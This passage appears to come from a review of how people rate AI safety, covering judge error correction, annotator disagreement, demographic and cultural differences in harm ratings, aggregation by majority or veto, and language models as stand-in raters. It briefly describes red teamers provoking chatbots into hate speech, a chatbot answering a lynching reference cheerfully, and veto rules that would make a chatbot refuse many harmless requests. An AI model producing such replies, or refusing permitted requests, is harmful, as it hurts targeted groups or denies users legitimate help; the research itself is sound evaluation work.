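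Organisers could reduce these problems by having people check a random sample of both accepted and rejected attempts, then using the results to correct the success rate. Suppose a judge with the error rates from *AI Security Leaderboard* marks 30% of attacks as successful. The true rate is (0.30 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023), or about 37%. The correction depends on the accuracy of the human labels, and the organiser would need a new sample for each new subject or model.

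### Error, ambiguity and values

Most of these remedies treat disagreement as a fault. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, argue that disagreement has three sources, each needing a different response. They examined 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. For each rater, they trained a simple model to predict that person's verdicts from features of the conversation, such as false claims or a change of subject. They then compared the rules this model learned with those of a model trained on safety experts' verdicts.

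Some raters mistakenly called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although their job was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions and checks on the work can fix both this error and others, such as overlooking a warning in a long answer.

Other raters marked a reply as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The rules didn't clearly say whether changing the subject was enough. *STAR*'s raters similarly disagreed about whether harmful stereotypes in a fictional story broke a rule. In these cases the organiser has to decide what the rule means and rewrite it, because more training on the same rules won't help.

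The third source of disagreement is a difference in values, where people understand the question but disagree about what is harmful. Some of these values differ between groups, and a majority vote hides those differences.

It can be hard to tell whether evaluators disagree because a question is ambiguous or because their values differ. If the psychiatrists' instructions had said whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI, their scores would probably have been closer, but whoever wrote the instruction would have sided with one psychiatrist over another. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that clarifying a rule often involves such a choice.

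An organiser could separate the three causes of disagreement by returning disputed answers to the raters twice, first pointing out anything a rater had missed and then explaining what the rule was meant to cover. If raters still disagree, the organiser should report how they split and whose judgement decided the result.

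## Whether an evaluator's background changes the verdict

Some disagreement between evaluators remains after an organiser has corrected mistakes and clarified the rules. To test whether it is related to their backgrounds, researchers have many people rate the same outputs and then compare the ratings between groups. Most of the main experiments come from teams at Google, and many share authors or data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

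### Chatbot conversations in the United States and India

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. For the larger set, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. For the smaller set, 123 Americans each judged all 350 conversations. Raters answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and the promotion of products or people. A single "yes" made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe", so two raters could reach the same verdict for unrelated reasons.

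*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation from the smaller collection in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user got back. Among the 104 raters whose work the researchers considered reliable, 16 of 23 Black raters called the reply unsafe, compared with 9 of 25 white raters. The history of lynching makes the gap easy to understand, but the researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, and with groups this small, a few of the 350 conversations could show such a gap by chance.

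In their full analysis, which covers both collections, combinations of traits mattered, especially for South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous and South Asian raters also reacted particularly strongly to more harmful conversations, though only ten raters were Indigenous.

*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) compared American and Indian raters using 96 people's ratings of the 990 conversations. On average, two Americans disagreed on about one of the 24 questions about a conversation, while two Indians disagreed on more than two. Women also agreed with one another more than men did. These figures measure agreement within each group, not which group was stricter.

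About a quarter of the conversations were called unsafe by 15 to 25 of the 40 raters. A panel of three drawn at random from those 40 would call such a conversation unsafe between a third and two-thirds of the time. Most safety datasets have only three to five ratings per item, so their verdicts on such conversations depend heavily on who rated them.

The company's own safety specialists also judged the 350 conversations, and Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues report that their verdict differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In 30% of cases the specialists said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. The specialists also write the guidelines for such ratings, so they may have applied standards that the crowd did not share.

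### Raters who belong to the group under attack

In *STAR*, red teamers tried to make a chatbot produce hate speech or stereotypes about groups defined by gender, ethnicity or both. Members of the targeted group rated most of these conversations, and outsiders rated some for comparison.

| Type of harm | Outsiders who said the chatbot broke the rule | Group members who said so | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
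| Hate speech | 41% | 50% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 41% | 44% | 0.37 |

For both types together, the rate for members is 45%. The paper gives the rate for outsiders as 30% in one place and 39% in another. Outsiders' rate was 41% for each type separately, so the real gap was probably about five percentage points, not fifteen. Only 17% of the conversations had ratings from both members and outsiders, so some of the gap may come from differences between the conversations each group judged.

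Written explanations suggest that the two groups looked for different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, and more likely to accept an answer because it contained a disclaimer. So outsiders were not simply more lenient, and a developer that used only members might miss some problems that outsiders would flag.

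*STAR* also tested whether members of a group are better at red teaming attacks on that group. Members made half of the attacks and outsiders made the other half, and their success rates did not differ significantly. Kim and colleagues' study of South Korean graduates lacked this comparison. The *STAR* result weakens the argument that people need to have experienced a prejudice to provoke it, at least when everyone gets detailed instructions about which group and which rule to target. It leaves open whether members would find more if they could choose their own approach.

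### Images and thirty groups of raters

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with AI-generated images. The researchers recruited 637 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnic groups. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 pairs of a written request and the image an AI system made from it. Each person rated about 50 pairs for harm on a five-point scale. The researchers favoured pairs on which trained raters had already disagreed, so background probably matters less for ordinary images than it did in this experiment.

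The average differences were small. When a woman and a man rated the same image, the chance that the woman gave the higher score was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The chance that a Black rater gave a higher score than a white one was 0.57. Between the youngest and oldest generations, the figure was 0.503, which is statistically significant but hardly matters in practice.

The researchers then simulated what would happen if a developer used only a few raters. For each pair, they drew five ratings from one ethnic group and five from everyone else, and counted a side's verdict as unsafe if its average score passed a threshold. They repeated this 100 times and counted the pairs on which the two sides reached opposite verdicts at least half the time. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 "bias" pairs that the other raters had marked safe, or 5% to 6% of the 450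 pairs of that type. White raters marked 17 pairs safe that everyone else flagged.

These counts are less certain than 100 repetitions might suggest. Each pair had only about six ratings from each ethnic group, so the draws mostly reused the same few people. If those six happened to be strict, they would look strict in every repetition. Running the same simulation on randomly formed groups of six would show how many of the 24 to 28 pairs are due to luck.

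Rastogi and colleagues also compared their raters with people trained in safety policy. On "bias" images, the trained raters missed many harms that the diverse pool reported. In the DICES conversations, by contrast, specialists flagged far more than the crowd. Specialists are not reliably stricter or more lenient than the public. Nobody had recorded the trained raters' backgrounds, so the difference could come from their training, their backgrounds or both.

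### Harm to oneself and harm to others

The DIVE raters scored each image from 0 to 4 on how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) compared the two scores in *Just a strange pic*. This is a second analysis of the same ratings, so it does not independently confirm the first.

| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
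| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |

Every group expected others to find the images more harmful than they did themselves. The groups also differed less when predicting others' views than when giving their own. The gap between Black and white raters fell from 0.39 to 0.19, and the gap between women and men from 0.21 to 0.08. An organiser can therefore reduce the influence of background by asking raters how harmful other people would find the images, but the answers will then be partly guesses.

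The differences between groups of raters barely changed when Wang and colleagues removed 350 sexual or gender-related pairs from the comparison of women and men, and 200 pairs about race or nationality from the comparison of white and other raters. This suggests that the differences did not arise mainly from women and people of colour reacting to images of people like themselves. A developer that consults women only about sexism would therefore miss some of the ways their ratings differ from men's.

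The raters' written comments show that some disagreement had nothing to do with values. Many people thought an image of a sleeping man covered in red paint looked violent because they mistook the paint for blood. Others were disturbed by faces the image generator had distorted, and some judged the request instead of the picture.

### Splitting a rating into its parts

Comparing group averages can mislead if the groups differ in other ways, or if one group happens to include a few very strict people. Saakyan and colleagues therefore used a multilevel model, a statistical method that estimates several influences on a rating at once. They applied it to the eight datasets from their review, including DIVE and the larger DICES collection.

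The basic version treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + item + rater + remainder

The item term says how much more harmful than average people find this output. The rater term says how much stricter this person is than average, across everything they judged. The remainder is whatever the other terms don't explain. The researchers then added terms for background:

rating = overall average + item + rater + demographics + cultural zone + remainder

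Suppose the average rating is 1.0 and an image is worse than most, which adds 1.2. The rater is personally lenient, which subtracts 0.4. Their age, gender and ethnicity add 0.1, their cultural zone adds 0.2, and the remainder subtracts 0.1, giving a rating of 2.0. The basic model would count the 0.3 from background as part of this person's own strictness. If background matters, adding it to the model should therefore reduce the variation attributed to individual differences between raters. For yes-or-no ratings, the same terms determine the odds of a "yes".

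Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to the basic model improved its fit in six of the eight datasets, but reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only about 5% on average. Adding cultural zone instead improved the model about as much. Adding cultural zone to a model that already included demographics improved the fit in six datasets and reduced the unexplained variation by another 4.6% on average.

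Cultural zone added nothing to demographics in two datasets, DIVE and NLPositionality. NLPositionality was a poor test because nearly all its raters came from one zone. The largest reduction, 18.5%, came from CulturalFrames, in which people from each culture rated a separate set of images, so differences between the images may account for some of it. Without CulturalFrames, the average reduction falls to 2.7%.

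Adding raters' demographics to a model of the D3 dataset clearly improved the model's fit but explained just 0.8% of the variation between raters. D3 has about 153,000 ratings, enough to detect very slight patterns, so a better fit doesn't imply a large effect.

### How a small average can hide changed verdicts

A characteristic that explains 5% of the variation between raters could still change verdicts. That figure measures how strict people are overall, and two groups can be equally strict while objecting to different things.

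Suppose two groups judge 100 answers and agree on 90. Each group finds a different five of the remaining ten unsafe. Both groups flag the same number of answers, so the average difference between them is zero, but ten verdicts depend on which group the developer asked. The model's terms for demographics and cultural zone cannot show this disagreement, because each term adds the same amount to every item a person rates.

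Small differences in strictness can also change the verdict when opinion is nearly even. If 48% of one group and 53% of another would call an answer unsafe, the two groups reach opposite majority verdicts. The same five-point gap would not change the verdict on an answer that 90% of people call unsafe.

### Items that only one culture finds unsafe

To count such cases, Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four quadrants using two scales from an international survey of values. One scale runs from traditional to secular, and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. They then looked for items that people in exactly one quadrant would consider unsafe.

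The researchers first count how many raters from each quadrant called the item unsafe. A quadrant needs at least three ratings, and they generally can't all come from one gender, age group or ethnic group. The researchers use the count to estimate *H*, the probability that most people in the quadrant would call the item unsafe. They initially treat every possible share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then update on the ratings, which keeps a few ratings from producing near-certainty. A quadrant's score is its *H* multiplied by (1 − *H*) for each of the other quadrants. An item is "culturally sensitive" if exactly one quadrant scores above 0.5.

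One of their examples is a comment that calls the Roman Catholic Church "disgusting" and asks how many more decades it will need to "wise up". All five raters from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant found the comment offensive, but none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did. *H* is about 0.98 for the first quadrant and 0.002 for the second. The first quadrant's score is therefore 0.98 × 0.998, or about 0.98, far above the threshold.

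| Dataset | Items tested | Culturally sensitive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 887 | 123 | 13.9% |
| DICES, larger collection | 990 | 130 | 13.1% |
| CREHate, on toxic language | 1,562 | 174 | 11.1% |
| D3, on offensive language | 4,453 | 485 | 10.9% |
| Severity, on types of harmful content | 66 | 2 | 3.0% |

In the DICES dataset, raters from traditional, survival-oriented cultures and raters from secular, self-expressive cultures disagreed about 130 sensitive conversations. The first group considered 107 of them unsafe, and the second group considered the other 23 unsafe. The raters lived in India and the United States, so the first group was presumably Indian and the second American. If so, a developer that used only American raters would have passed 107 conversations that most Indian raters probably considered unsafe.

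The threshold of 0.5 is lenient. If two of three raters in one quadrant call an item unsafe and none of the three in another do, the item qualifies with a score of 0.64. If a third of the people in both quadrants would call an item unsafe, there is no cultural difference, but with three raters from each, chance alone would make the item look sensitive about 19% of the time. At a threshold of 0.7, that falls to about 2%. Most of the datasets have many more ratings per item, so their error rates should be lower, but some of the 10% must be noise. When Saakyan and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.7, the overall share fell to about 3%.

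Even 3% would be 30,000 verdicts in a set of a million. The true share could be higher in some datasets, since the definition leaves out items on which the quadrants split two against two. But the researchers counted any DIVE rating above the lowest as "unsafe", which makes disagreement easier to find.

### Group labels as a proxy

Sceptics can point out that if demographics account for about 5% of the variation between raters, about 95% lies within groups. Two women of the same age and ethnicity can easily disagree more than the average woman and the average man. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that people's moral values or individual rating habits predict their verdicts better than group labels do. They also warn that treating a group's average as a fact about its members is stereotyping.

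Country is an even cruder label because it ignores differences within a nation. The survey's "Latin America" zone includes the Philippines, and a quadrant can combine East Asian and Orthodox European countries. In these analyses, a rater's culture means the typical answers of their country, whatever the rater personally believes.

Individual raters are also inconsistent over time. When Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues had 19 people rate the same conversations again after four months, 11 changed at least ten answers, and one changed 3,199. Researchers try to exclude careless raters, but an automatic rule could also exclude people who sincerely hold a minority view, because one warning sign is unusually frequent disagreement with everyone else. Homan and colleagues used this sign among others, but checked suspicious raters by hand before removing them.

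Some studies find little difference between groups. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 550 people what someone should do in everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. Raters from the United States, England and other countries each favoured the more empathetic action 42% of the time. The rates for women and men differed by two percentage points. Only the youngest raters stood out slightly, at 47%.

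The study did not test safety, and most of the raters were American or British. It also compared averages across more than 2,000 dilemmas, which could hide opposite choices in particular cases. It is still useful evidence against assuming that background affects every judgement. A developer should check whether background matters for the type of harm in question.

The main reply to the sceptics is that recruiting by demographics is easier than recruiting by values. Labour platforms already record age, gender and country, whereas measuring values requires a questionnaire, and finding people with rare combinations of values could take a long time. Recruiting from several countries should usually produce more varied values than recruiting from one place, even though country predicts a person's values poorly. Narrower groups may be better proxies. In DIVE, Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with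 one another about 1.4 times as much as with outsiders, while the ratio for all raters of that age was only 1.04. But comparing groups that narrow requires dozens of them.

Organisers could also recruit by group and ask evaluators a few questions about their values, then check whether those values explain the differences between groups. If they do, later studies could recruit by values directly.

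### Three ways to settle a split verdict

Once an organiser knows that groups disagree, someone has to decide how to handle the disagreement. The 13 ratings of the comment about the Catholic Church show how much the choice of method matters.

| Method | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 5 of 13 say unsafe | Safe |
| Veto for the traditional quadrant | 5 of 5 say unsafe | Unsafe |
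| Separate reporting | 100% in one quadrant, 0% in the other | No single verdict |

A majority vote is simple and gives every rater equal weight, but the verdict then depends on which raters were recruited. A panel with eight people from the traditional quadrant and five from the secular one would probably have judged the comment unsafe by eight votes to five, even though neither group's opinions had changed. Weighting the groups by population would stop the mix of recruits from deciding the verdict, but a small group would then lose almost every time, including when the comment insults that group.

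For hate speech and stereotypes, *STAR* gave small groups more protection than a veto does. In its normal procedure, only members of the targeted group rated the conversations or settled disagreements. *STAR* argues that a majority could otherwise override members' views.

A veto requires deciding who is affected, and a cultural quadrant is a poor way to decide. The comment about the Church is aimed at a powerful institution, and letting its sympathisers veto criticism would protect it from legitimate complaints. Another of Saakyan and colleagues' examples congratulates Uganda on fighting homosexuality. It threatens gay people, who live in every quadrant, but while 11 of 15 raters from the secular, self-expressive quadrant found it harmful, only one of five from the secular, survival-oriented quadrant did.

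Each additional group with a veto also makes it more likely that a harmless answer will be rejected. If ten groups each have a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless answer, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will object about 40% of the time. A chatbot trained on such verdicts would refuse many requests. Organisers could limit this by giving a veto only to the group an answer is about, and only when a clear majority of a reasonably large sample objects.

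Separate reporting keeps the information that the other methods discard, but it should include the uncertainty that comes from small samples. Saakyan and colleagues' method estimates that the share of people who would object to the comment about the Church is probably between 54% and almost 100% in the traditional quadrant, and between almost zero and 34% in the secular one. Those ranges don't overlap, so the disagreement is probably real, although its size is uncertain.

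But the chatbot still has to either write the comment or not. *STAR* similarly says that red teaming has to end in clear recommendations. Separate reports therefore work best when the developer has published a rule in advance for settling disagreements. For example, the rule might be to follow the targeted group on slurs and the majority on matters of taste. Readers could then see which verdicts the rule had changed and argue with the rule.

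### Language models as substitute raters

If developers can't recruit enough people from every group, they might ask a language model to answer as those people would. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small model from Google. When they gave the model no information about the rater, its scores barely correlated with people's scores (0.02, where 1 is perfect). When they told it to answer as, for example, a young Black woman, the correlation rose to 0.23, which is still far too weak for the model to replace human raters.

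Saakyan and colleagues tested whether four models could predict each cultural quadrant's verdict on items from three datasets. They trained two small models on human ratings and gave two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, only instructions. On two of the datasets, all four models did better than a rule that labels everything unsafe. On D3, the only one of the three with raters from all four quadrants, they did not consistently beat that rule.

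*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test, in which 45 models predicted how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than assuming that people choose every answer equally often. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. On questions where groups tend to differ, the leading models were worse at predicting a specific group than at predicting the general population. Their scores fell most for groups defined by how religious they were, by about ten points, and least for groups defined by gender, by about one. Models may therefore be least reliable on the kinds of difference that separate the cultural quadrants.

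Part of the problem comes from the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. Hu and colleagues found that this training improved predictions when people mostly agreed and made them worse when people were deeply divided. Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similar problem in models' advice. They told 25 models to commit to one action in each dilemma and asked each model 20 times. Where people split evenly, a model still gave the same advice more than 90% of the time on average. Using several models doesn't solve this, because ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time, so a panel of them could look unanimous on a question that divides people evenly.

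These studies did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. Hu and colleagues found that larger models predicted people's answers more accurately, although giving a model more time to reason did not help. Developers would still need real ratings from each group to check whether a new model's predictions were accurate enough. A group also has no say in the result when a model predicts its ratings.

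Models may be more useful for deciding which items need human raters. Saakyan and colleagues trained two small models to tell culturally sensitive items from items that every quadrant considered safe. The better one scored 0.72 on a measure that combines the share of sensitive items it caught with the share of the items it flagged that were sensitive. This was a modest gain over calling every item sensitive, which would have scored about 0.67.

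Even a modest filter could reduce the number of human ratings needed. Suppose a developer has 1,000 items, of which 110 are sensitive, and a model that catches 72% of those and wrongly flags 28% of the rest. The model would flag 328 items for raters from every quadrant, made up of 79 sensitive items and 249 false alarms. It would miss 31 sensitive items, but the developer would need only about a third as many human ratings as it would for all 1,000.
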